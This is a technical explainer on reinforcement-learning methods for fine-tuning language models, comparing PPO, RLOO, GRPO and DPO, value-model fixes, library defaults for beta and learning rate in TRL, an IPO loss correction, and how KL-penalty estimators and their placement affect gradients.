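Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere argue that PPO addresses problems that mostly don't arise in RLHF. A game-playing network starts from random weights, so its early behaviour varies wildly and a single bad update can destroy what it has learned. An RLHF policy starts as a capable language model that puts most of the probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. If the gradients are already fairly stable, using a value model to reduce their variance adds bias for little benefit.

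"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested PPO's λ and clipping settings on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Reward rose with each increase in λ, which controls the trade-off between bias and variance in PPO's advantage estimates, across the four values tried (0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1). Turning off clipping did no harm and may have helped slightly, but clipping had affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average.

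Ahmadian and colleagues kept the KL penalty, a different constraint from clipping, and call it crucial for coherent text. Despite the apparent conflict, they may agree with Zheng and colleagues that some constraint is necessary.

Finally, they object to treating each token as a separate decision. Since the reward model scores only the complete response, they treat the whole response as a single action. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is then enough. It raises or lowers the log-probability of a response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average of past rewards.

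REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. The policy writes k responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the other k − 1:

A_i = R_i − (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

If four responses have rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, the first gets an advantage of 3 − 5/3 = 1.33, the last gets −1.33, and the other two get 0. RLOO needs no value model, but it has to generate several responses for every prompt.

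Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on the Reddit summaries and the dialogues, with GPT-4 as judge. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the reference text. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, and it still uses a value model.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogues, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogues, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
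| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

PPO comes last in every column, but the table doesn't show that the value model is always the cause. On the Llama dialogues, changing λ and removing the clipping closes 20 points of the 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO while keeping the value model. Since removing the clipping alone made little difference, most of that improvement probably comes from λ.

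Some results also suggest that PPO was not at its best. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with k = 4, and a judge may mark down very short answers whatever algorithm produced them. On summaries, Huang and colleagues' best PPO run, which used a Pythia model of the same size, won nearly 80 percent of its comparisons. The two percentages come from different judges and are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt that 67.6 percent is the best PPO can do. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check the judge against people or study over-optimisation of the reward model.

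### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model. They subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

For rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, GRPO's advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and keeps PPO's clipped ratio. If it didn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, its advantages would equal RLOO's up to a constant factor.

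Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences in reward. If the four rewards were 2.03, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.01, GRPO's advantages would still be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, while RLOO's largest would be 0.013. This matters most with a learned reward model, whose scores nearly always differ a little. When all the rewards in a group are equal, as often happens with right-or-wrong scoring, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

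Guo and colleagues argue against the value model partly because it is usually about as large as the policy, which adds to the memory and compute that training needs. They also doubt that it can predict the outcome of long reasoning from a partial answer. The policy often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer contains little information about whether the final one will be correct.

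Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, which they describe as the default in most open-source PPO implementations, but almost as well at λ = 1. A researcher who tested PPO only at this default would have concluded that GRPO learns much better. Guo and colleagues instead recommend GRPO because it saves memory, computation and the effort of tuning λ.

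The field has largely moved to methods without a value model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes these methods as the default for language models, whereas value models dominate in the rest of reinforcement learning. *Le Critique* (2026) attributes the change to the burden of maintaining a second model and the poor results of badly fitted value models. It identifies the loss of credit assignment for individual steps as the drawback.

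### Repairing the value model

In 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance ran PPO on competition mathematics and saw responses shrink and scores fall soon after training began. They argued that the problem was how people trained value models, and identified two causes, both common practices in RLHF.

One default is to start the value model as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI in this and expected it to improve the early updates. But a reward model is trained to score only complete responses, and it tends to give lower scores to text that is further from complete. When used as a value model, it therefore predicts low values at the first tokens and higher ones as the response goes on, which makes every token seem to improve the outcome. Each token's advantage sums the prediction errors from that token onward, so the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit.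 The policy learns to favour those tokens and writes shorter responses. Yuan and colleagues first train the value model on responses from a frozen policy until its predictions fit the returns.

The other cause is the use of λ = 0.95 to compute the value model's training targets. Over a long response, the final reward shrinks to almost nothing before it reaches the early tokens, and the value model mostly learns from its own predictions. The fix was to set λ to 1 for the value model and keep it at 0.95 for the policy.

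With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, a model trained with ordinary PPO solved 5.6 percent of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO and 41.9 percent for PPO with both repairs. Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the value model's at 1. The policy solved 41.3 percent of the problems with λ at 0.95 and 41.9 percent at 0.99, but only 29.4 percent at 1.

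λ = 1 was thus the best setting in Ahmadian and colleagues' test and the worst in this one. Both results make sense if the best λ depends on the quality of the value model. With poor predictions, it is better to wait for the actual reward, while good predictions can reduce the variance without adding much bias. No single experiment has tested this explanation across all three settings, which also differ in response length and type of reward.

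In a follow-up, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make the policy's λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 · l)

This sets the policy's λ to 0.8 for responses of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the usual default of 0.95 would suit responses of about 400 tokens. With this and six other changes, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 60 on AIME 2024. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a strong method without a value model, scored 50. The score dropped to 11 without the value model's preliminary training, to 33 when the value model and the policy shared the same λ, and to 45 when the policy's λ was fixed.

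These ablations show that the value model needs the repairs, but the ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence that having a value model is better. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, a change unrelated to the value model, and the score falls to 54 without this imitation. It samples 16 responses per prompt, so it gives up one of PPO's practical advantages, which is that PPO can learn from a single response per prompt.

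Later work found these fixes insufficient. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopts both of Yuan and colleagues' techniques, reports that the value model still learns poorly, and proposes one that reasons in words before giving an estimate. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary value model by stopping responses at intermediate points, having the policy continue each one many times, and taking the share of correct continuations as the true value. This share often rose or fell sharply from one step to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat.

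Li and colleagues relate the flatness partly to the training target. With λ = 1 and a single final reward R, every token in a response has the same target, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (V_t − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

The second part of the loss penalises any difference between the predictions for one response, even when the true values differ. With unlimited data the loss would still be lowest at the true values, so the problem comes from learning on limited samples. Neighbouring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, because the texts up to them are almost the same. Li and colleagues therefore train the value model at only three widely spaced points per response. This reduced its error by 36, 11 and 21 percent at three stages of the response and improved the resulting policies.

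### When a value model is worth its cost

Most of these comparisons used one batch size, which may explain some of their disagreements. Wei and colleagues varied the number of responses per update in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They reasoned that a larger batch averages out noise but cannot remove bias. If c measures how well a method's average gradient points in the right direction, ν how noisy its gradients are and B the batch size, the expected agreement with the true direction is approximately:

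c / √(1 + ν / B)

Suppose PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 100, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000. With 100 responses, PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO reaches 0.30. With 10,000 responses, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO reaches 0.95. They are equal at 1,500 responses.

In training runs on mathematics with a three-billion-parameter model, PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes. GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its value model at a batch size of 256, and overtook the version that relied on it most at about 1,000. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO caught up only at 2,048, the largest batch size tested, though that experiment used a single seed. Once GRPO had caught up, it needed less computation for the same result. A value model is therefore most useful when generating responses takes a lot of computation and batches have to be small.

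The PPO in this study differs considerably from the version in the libraries. Its λ depends on response length, but its value model trains with a λ of 1 and receives information hidden from the policy. In the mathematics runs, that information included the correct answer and a worked solution. The finding that PPO performs best with small batches may therefore not hold for TRL's PPO trainer with its default λ of 0.95.

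## The DPO trainer

DPO avoids the trouble with value models by dropping PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) merged the reward model and the reinforcement learning into a single loss that researchers can minimise on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning. DPO became the first preference method many researchers tried, usually with a β of 0.1.

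### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which gives each response the probability π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

RLHF optimizes a policy for a given reward, while this equation gives the reward for which a given policy is best.

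The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 responses of 50 tokens, so no program can compute the sum. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The term β · log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one:

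P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β · log [ π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log [ π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and takes the negative logarithm, as in the loss for a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β · ( log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] ) )

β times a response's log-ratio is its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality. If the reference model gives every response some probability, a policy can express any reward function this way, up to a constant for each prompt. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) objects that Z may be infinite if responses can be of any length and the reward does not shrink as they get longer. Since training code cuts responses off at some maximum length, this is mainly a gap in the theory.

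The DPO loss keeps both of the older assumptions. The Bradley–Terry curve converts people's choices into reward gaps, and the KL-regularised objective converts reward gaps into probabilities. A researcher who distrusts Bradley–Terry reward models therefore doesn't avoid them by choosing DPO. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between A and B, the ideal DPO policy at a β of 0.1 gives A 98 percent of the time, as does the ideal RLHF policy.

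### One pair at two values of β

Suppose that partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +5 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −5. The policy is then 148 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and 1/148 as likely to produce the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
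|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.1 |
| Predicted chance of preferring the chosen response | 73% | 52.5% |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Weight of the pair, σ(−margin) | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Difference in log-ratios needed for 73% | 10 | 100 |

At the smaller β, the same change in the policy implies almost no preference, so the policy has to move ten times as far in log-ratios to fit the same label. A small β therefore restrains the policy less, as in PPO.

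The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to β and to the weight in the table. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this weighting. When summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting model began repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

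Since most datasets have one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, however large it already is. In practice, the policy stops moving because training ends. How far it moves depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data as well as on β, so a β that works well at one learning rate may work poorly at another.

### How DPO became a common first method

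When the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source code, and most openly released "aligned" models had been through only supervised fine-tuning. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that it took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Then Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and other models set off a wave of post-training research.

TRL had a DPO trainer by 8 August 2023, when Hugging Face published a tutorial on using it to fine-tune Llama 2. The trainer needs a file with columns for the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and several public datasets were already in roughly that form. One was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated the responses, so users did not have to hire labellers.

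DPO also runs on modest hardware, because it needs only the policy and the reference model. Only one of them has to be in memory at a time, because the responses never change. Hugging Face's trainer has an option to compute all the reference model's probabilities before training and then unload the model. Users can also save memory by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original model frozen. The program can then switch the adapter off to get the reference model. The documentation for TRL 0.9.4 includes a DPO benchmark with a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a single Tesla T4, an older and fairly cheap GPU.

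Hugging Face's Zephyr provided a recipe to copy. *Zephyr* reports a β of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5e-7, a batch size of 32, and three passes over the preference data after one pass of supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face published recipes like this one in its Alignment Handbook, a collection of scripts and configuration files built on TRL. Not all of these settings had strong evidence behind them. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes that the scores in the Zephyr team's comparison of training lengths differed by amounts that people often consider noise.

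Lambert thinks DPO's most important effect is that it lowers the barrier to entry. DPO takes less computation than PPO and is easier to write from scratch and to get working on both toy and real problems. These advantages helped make DPO the structural default in TRL, and it still is.

### Where β = 0.1 comes from

The default β comes from an appendix to the original DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 1e-6 by default, but set β to 0.5 for summarisation. They wrote that they had not meaningfully tuned β for summarisation, and they gave no reason for either value.

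"Direct Preference Optimization" varies β in only one experiment, on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, using values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The experiment was meant to show how much reward DPO could get at different distances from the reference model, not to find a β that would suit other tasks. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so both reward and distance could be measured exactly. With human preferences, there is no such measure of reward to tune β against.

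TRL's DPO trainer already defaulted to a β of 0.1 in an early version that offered only two losses. The documentation for version 0.9.4 says β is "typically something in the range of 0.1 to 0.5". That range probably comes from the DPO paper's appendix, where the two values are 0.1 and 0.5. The chip company Cerebras based its library's DPO loss on TRL's file and repeats both the default and the sentence about the range. Ludwig and EasyDeL, two other training libraries, also default to 0.1. The agreement among these libraries is therefore not independent evidence that 0.1 is a good value.

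TRL and EasyDeL explain β differently. TRL's documentation states that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model, which follows from the derivation. EasyDeL's help text also says that β controls this deviation, but adds that higher values make training focus more on matching preferences. A user who wanted the policy to follow the preference data more closely might therefore raise β and get a policy that stayed closer to the reference model.

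Hugging Face later tested β more widely. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a page in the Alignment Handbook, describes runs with two seven-billion-parameter models and ten values of β: 0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The team included 0.01, a tenth of the default and well outside the "typical" range, because it had found that such a small value could work in some configurations. The runs kept the learning rate fixed, so they cannot show whether the best β changes with it.

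TRL took longer to adopt the paper's learning rate. In version 0.9.4, the default was 5e-5, fifty times the paper's value and a hundred times Zephyr's. It came from the general training class on which TRL builds its trainers and was not chosen for DPO. The documentation's example set β to 0.1 but did not set a learning rate, so anyone who copied it used the paper's β with TRL's default learning rate. This may have mattered more than β did, since Interconnects describes getting the learning rate right as clearly necessary for scaling DPO to larger models. The mismatch was smaller for people who trained adapters, for which Hugging Face now recommends about 1e-5. The current default for full training is 1e-6, as in the paper.

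The reference model is a less visible default. If a TRL user doesn't specify one, the trainer uses the starting model as it is. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the responses in the dataset came from the reference model. When the responses came from another model, the researchers first fine-tuned on the chosen ones to bring the reference model closer to the data. TRL's documentation for version 0.9.4 told users to begin with supervised fine-tuning for this reason. The current opening example goes straight to DPO, training a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback responses that other models wrote.

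### The IPO correction

The DPO trainer also offers other losses, and for a time one of them was wrong. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) came from the DeepMind researchers who had pointed out that labels without disagreement can push the policy to extremes. With Δ for the difference between the two log-ratios, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, write its loss in a form equivalent to:

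IPO loss = (β · Δ − 1/2)²

The loss is lowest when the gap Δ is 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. Training stops widening the gap once it reaches that size, even if every label agrees, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

In a January 2024 blog post, Hugging Face used the runs described above to compare DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad. TRL's next release notes, *DPO important fixes*, report that the developers had fixed problems with the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results" in their newest experiments. *RLHF and alternatives*, a tutorial from the data-labelling company Argilla, told readers to install TRL's development version because of a "discrepancy" in IPO.

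The release notes don't describe the error, but the documentation for version 0.9.4 says that IPO averages the log-probabilities over a response's tokens, whereas DPO sums them. So the earlier code presumably summed them for both.

This changes what β means. If both responses have 100 tokens and β is 0.1, averaging sets a target gap of 5 per token, or 500 for the whole response. Summing sets a target of 5 for the whole response, which averaging would only give at a β of 10. Scanning β from 0.01 to 0.9 with summed losses would therefore be equivalent to scanning it from 1 to 90 with averaged ones. None of the runs would test IPO at the intended strengths, and a poor result would look like a weakness of the method. The release notes give no scores, so they don't show how far the correction moved IPO in the ranking.

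The error was hard to catch. Nguyen (2025), in a blog post favorable to IPO, points out that the original paper contains no experiments on aligning language models, so the library's developers had no numbers to reproduce. Averaging is also not the only reasonable reading of the method. Grinsztajn and colleagues, a group that includes IPO's lead author, write the ordinary loss with the log-probability of the whole response and derive the averaged form as a variant with a different optimal policy.

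The comparison's second weakness was its version of KTO. The launch script selected the "kto_pair" option, which the documentation for version 0.9.4 describes as a highly simplified version of KTO that Hugging Face does not recommend in most cases. Researchers who cite such a comparison are therefore citing results for three implementations, two of which differed from the methods they were named after.

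In the trainer, β defaults to 0.1 whichever loss the user selects, but it applies to whole responses in DPO and to per-token averages in IPO. At this default, DPO only weakly restrains the model from drifting away from the reference model, and IPO restrains it much less, so a study that compares the two losses at the default β is also comparing different strengths of restraint.

### The first comparison with PPO

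The claim that DPO can replace RLHF began with experiments by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to six billion parameters. On film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. Since both methods maximise the same objective, this suggests that DPO got closer than PPO to the best policy.

On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 chose DPO's output over the human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries in 58 percent of cases. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47 percent of the time when prompted only to pick the one that covered the important points better, and 54 percent when also prompted to consider concision. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference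 summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

The PPO baselines depended partly on the libraries. One of the film-review runs used TRL's default settings, though the researchers also tuned a version with larger batches and normalised rewards. For dialogue, they took a PPO model trained by trlX's developers, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it outperformed the untuned base model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better, and used a small fraction of the compute to generate answers. This is a good result for DPO, but the dialogue experiment did not compare it with a working PPO model.

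The summarisation baseline may have been weak too. Huang and colleagues' best PPO models later won a much larger share of comparisons on the same kind of post, although the judge and base models were different.

### A less accurate reward

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same data as their reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate, setting β to 0.05. They measured how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher reward on held-out comparisons. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.

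They suspect three causes. The reward model's loss applies only to the end token, while DPO's applies to every token. Only DPO's loss contains β. A reward model can also raise a score a lot by adjusting its last layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens for the same effect. They did not test these explanations separately.

A DPO policy can write well without ranking other models' summaries well, so its lower accuracy doesn't prove that it produces worse text. For the Reddit post about the writer's feelings for a friend, the one-billion-parameter DPO model wrote a summary that mentions the girlfriend, the new feelings and the question of what to do. The largest reward model scored this summary 1.35, well above the fine-tuned model's but below the PPO model's. This is only one example, and the PPO model had trained against a reward model of the same kind.

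### Falling probabilities of chosen responses

Huang and colleagues also found that the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected summaries generally fell during training, which means the policy was becoming less likely to write even the summaries that people had preferred. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, this is typical of DPO, which usually widens the gap between the two rewards by suppressing rejected responses rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

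The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −5 and −15 give the same margin as +5 and −5. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses 10 percent each, and all other responses combined 80 percent. If training lowers the chosen response to 5 percent and the rejected one to 0.1 percent, the loss falls, and the other responses now have 94.9 percent. This pair's loss does not depend on whether those other responses are good. The blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* makes the general point that a low DPO loss does not ensure good samples from the policy.

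The derivation doesn't rule this out in practice, because its guarantee concerns preferences over all possible responses and a dataset contains only a few for each prompt. With PPO, the policy generates some of the other responses during training and the reward model scores them. If the reward model gives the bad ones low scores, their probability falls.

DPO models nevertheless tend to write better than the models they start from. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, from researchers at Apple, offers an explanation. A small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the change in likelihood, so the probability of a whole response can drop sharply while most of its tokens stay about as likely as before. The researchers added a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses from falling, and found a better balance between text quality and performance on general benchmarks.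 This suggests that the drop in probability does some harm even when the output improves.

### Later comparisons and the case for DPO

Two studies from 2024 compared PPO and DPO more thoroughly, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* summarises both. Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO when carefully tuned. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues found that using PPO instead of DPO improved performance by 2.5 percent, while using better preference data improved it by 8 percent. They also found that DPO could match PPO with high-quality data. A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, likewise concludes that PPO with an explicit reward model can outperform DPO when carefully tuned.

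Recent papers still repeat the 2023 result as a general finding. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states that PPO performs worse than DPO in empirical evaluations, and cites only the original DPO paper. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats that DPO matches or exceeds PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the three tasks in the original paper. The claim accurately describes those experiments, but as a general comparison of the two algorithms it omits the later evidence and the condition of the PPO baselines.

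*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes the mixed results to coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the responses a good policy might write. DPO does well when the data is diverse, but PPO has the advantage when the policy needs to find responses unlike those in the data, because PPO generates new ones. The paper recommends PPO for such cases if the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost.

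That cost is a large part of the case for DPO. If Ivison and colleagues' figures hold in other settings, a team with a limited budget would usually gain more from better preference data than from switching to PPO. PPO's advantage also depends on careful tuning, which takes more runs and some experience, whereas Rafailov and colleagues got good results from DPO with almost no tuning. A newcomer may therefore get a better model from DPO, even if an expert could do better with PPO.

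A developer can also recover some of PPO's advantage by alternating between the two stages. The policy generates new responses, people or a reward model compare them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The 2025 survey says this iterative form learns more efficiently and is still very stable. TRL's online DPO trainer is in the experimental part of the library, so a user who starts with the stable DPO trainer gets the version that doesn't train on new responses from the policy.

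## How the KL penalty is computed

DPO's derivation builds the KL penalty into the loss, so training doesn't require measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference model. PPO and GRPO have to estimate that distance throughout training. A library's developers choose a formula for the estimate and a place in the code to apply it, and the objective printed in a paper specifies neither. Two formulas and two places are common, which gives four combinations. One follows the printed objective, one restrains the policy in a different way, one has no effect on average, and one pushes the policy away from the reference model.

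### Estimating the divergence from samples

The KL divergence between two language models is an average over every response the policy could write, which is far too many to add up. For a single token, a program could compute the divergence exactly from both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. But current vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*), and the program would have to store a number for each of them, from both models, at every position of every response. So libraries usually use only the two models' probabilities for the token that the policy wrote.

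Let r be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The two usual estimates are:

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the penalty. It is correct on average, but individual values vary widely and can be negative, even though a KL divergence never is. K3 adds the term r − 1, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so K3 is also correct on average. It is never negative and usually varies less. John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, described K3 in a blog post, and the original version of GRPO uses it. Summing the estimates over all tokens gives an estimate for the whole response.

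### Why a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient

InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. The code treats the KL estimate as a constant, and PPO makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, as it does any token with a low reward. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss, so the program differentiates the estimate and adjusts the policy's weights to reduce it.

The two placements have different effects because the divergence is a weighted average. Each possible token has a value, K, and the policy's probabilities are the weights. An update to the policy changes both, so the full gradient has two parts:

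gradient of the KL = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π]

The KL divergence is an average over tokens sampled from the policy, so its gradient has two parts, one from the change in the values being averaged and one from the change in the probabilities of sampling the tokens. A penalty in the loss supplies only the first part, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, while a penalty in the reward supplies only the second.

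To see the consequences, suppose a single token has two options. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5.

| | First option | Second option | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

Both estimates average 0.193, the true divergence. The gradient is the rate at which the divergence changes with the first option's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. Raising this logit by 0.1 increases the first option's probability from 0.800 to 0.816 and the divergence from 0.193 to 0.215. The exact gradient is 0.222.

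A small rise in the logit raises the first option's log-probability by 0.2 times the rise and lowers the second's by 0.8 times the rise, which lets us calculate what each combination gives.

| Combination | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) | 0.222 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) × 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 2.5) × (−0.8) | 0.300 |
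| K3 in the reward | 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.584 × (−0.8) | −0.078 |

Training moves the policy against the gradient of the penalty, so a positive gradient lowers the first option's probability from 0.8 towards the reference model's 0.5. Putting K1 in the reward lowers it with the right strength, while putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise.

Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The penalty is 0.584 for the second option and only 0.095 for the first, so the policy learns to avoid the second option, which it already chooses too rarely. The gradient grows as the policy drifts, and at probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 it is −0.310, four times as large.

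K3 in the loss moves the policy in the right direction, but 0.300 is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models and so averages over the reference model's choices instead of the policy's. Both divergences are zero when the models agree, and they hardly differ close to that point. With the policy at 0.55 and 0.45, the intended gradient is 0.0497 and the forward one is 0.0500.

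### The errors in open-source code

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out these gradients and warns that the errors might affect open-source projects such as TRL and open-instruct, as well as the published pseudocode for GRPO and later papers that borrowed its loss. Tang and Munos call it a bug that K3 in the loss enforces the swapped divergence, whereas other researchers had already noticed this and treated it as one design among several.

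Their reason is that K3 restrains the policy only by accident. When K3 is in the loss, its −log r term contributes nothing to the average gradient, as with K1. All the restraint comes from the r − 1 term, which was added only to reduce noise. Halving that term would keep the divergence estimate right on average but halve the restraint on the policy.

The accident also changes which policy is best. With R for the reward and a constant c that makes the probabilities add up to one, Tang and Munos give the best policy under the forward divergence as:

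π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.01, the worse response had a probability of about 4 in 10^44 under the intended penalty. With the same β, the forward divergence gives it a probability of 0.5 percent if each response is a single token.

Tang and Munos also describe an error that appears only in responses of more than one token. Suppose a policy has learned to write "Wait" in the middle of a solution and then check its work for 300 tokens, which the reference model rarely does. The full gradient penalizes "Wait" for the divergence over the whole check, because writing it made the check likely. A penalty applied token by token in the loss penalizes "Wait" only for its own divergence, so even an estimate with the right gradient for each token gives only part of the gradient for the response.

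The first test of how much this matters was a toy problem with 100 options. With K1 in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because K1's noise moved the policy around at random. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When a reward was added, training with K3 in the loss converged to the policy in the formula above instead of the intended one.

The results with language models were less dramatic. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a β of 0.001. Training with K3 in the loss reached about the same reward at any given divergence as training with the correct gradient. They suspect the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the choice of divergence hardly mattered.

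The difference was large when they trained the same model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, where the policy and reference start far apart. Using K3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradients steadily lowered the divergence, and lowered it faster when they included the effect on later tokens. This test favours the correct gradients because it measures success by the divergence they minimise. It shows that the error can be large, but not that it harms ordinary RLHF.

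### Training with all four combinations

Shah and colleagues ran the broader comparison in December 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH dataset. They used RLOO, sampling five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per problem from the current policy. They tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

Training with K3 in the reward failed completely or partially at every β, with both models. K1 in the loss should have behaved like training without a penalty, and in some runs it did. But Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen did at 1. (The paper lists Qwen at 0.1 as unstable in a caption but as stable in the text.) Shah and colleagues suggest that noise in the gradient caused the instability, even though the noise averages out to zero.

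K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable. The stability of K3 in the loss surprised the researchers, who had expected its wrong gradient to cause problems. They attribute it to K3 still reducing a real divergence at each token, though not the intended one. The result matters for the many people who use GRPO, which usually puts K3 in the loss.

They then compared the two stable combinations on new mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. The table shows the average relative improvement from using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss. The Qwen figures are for a β of 0.05.

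| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

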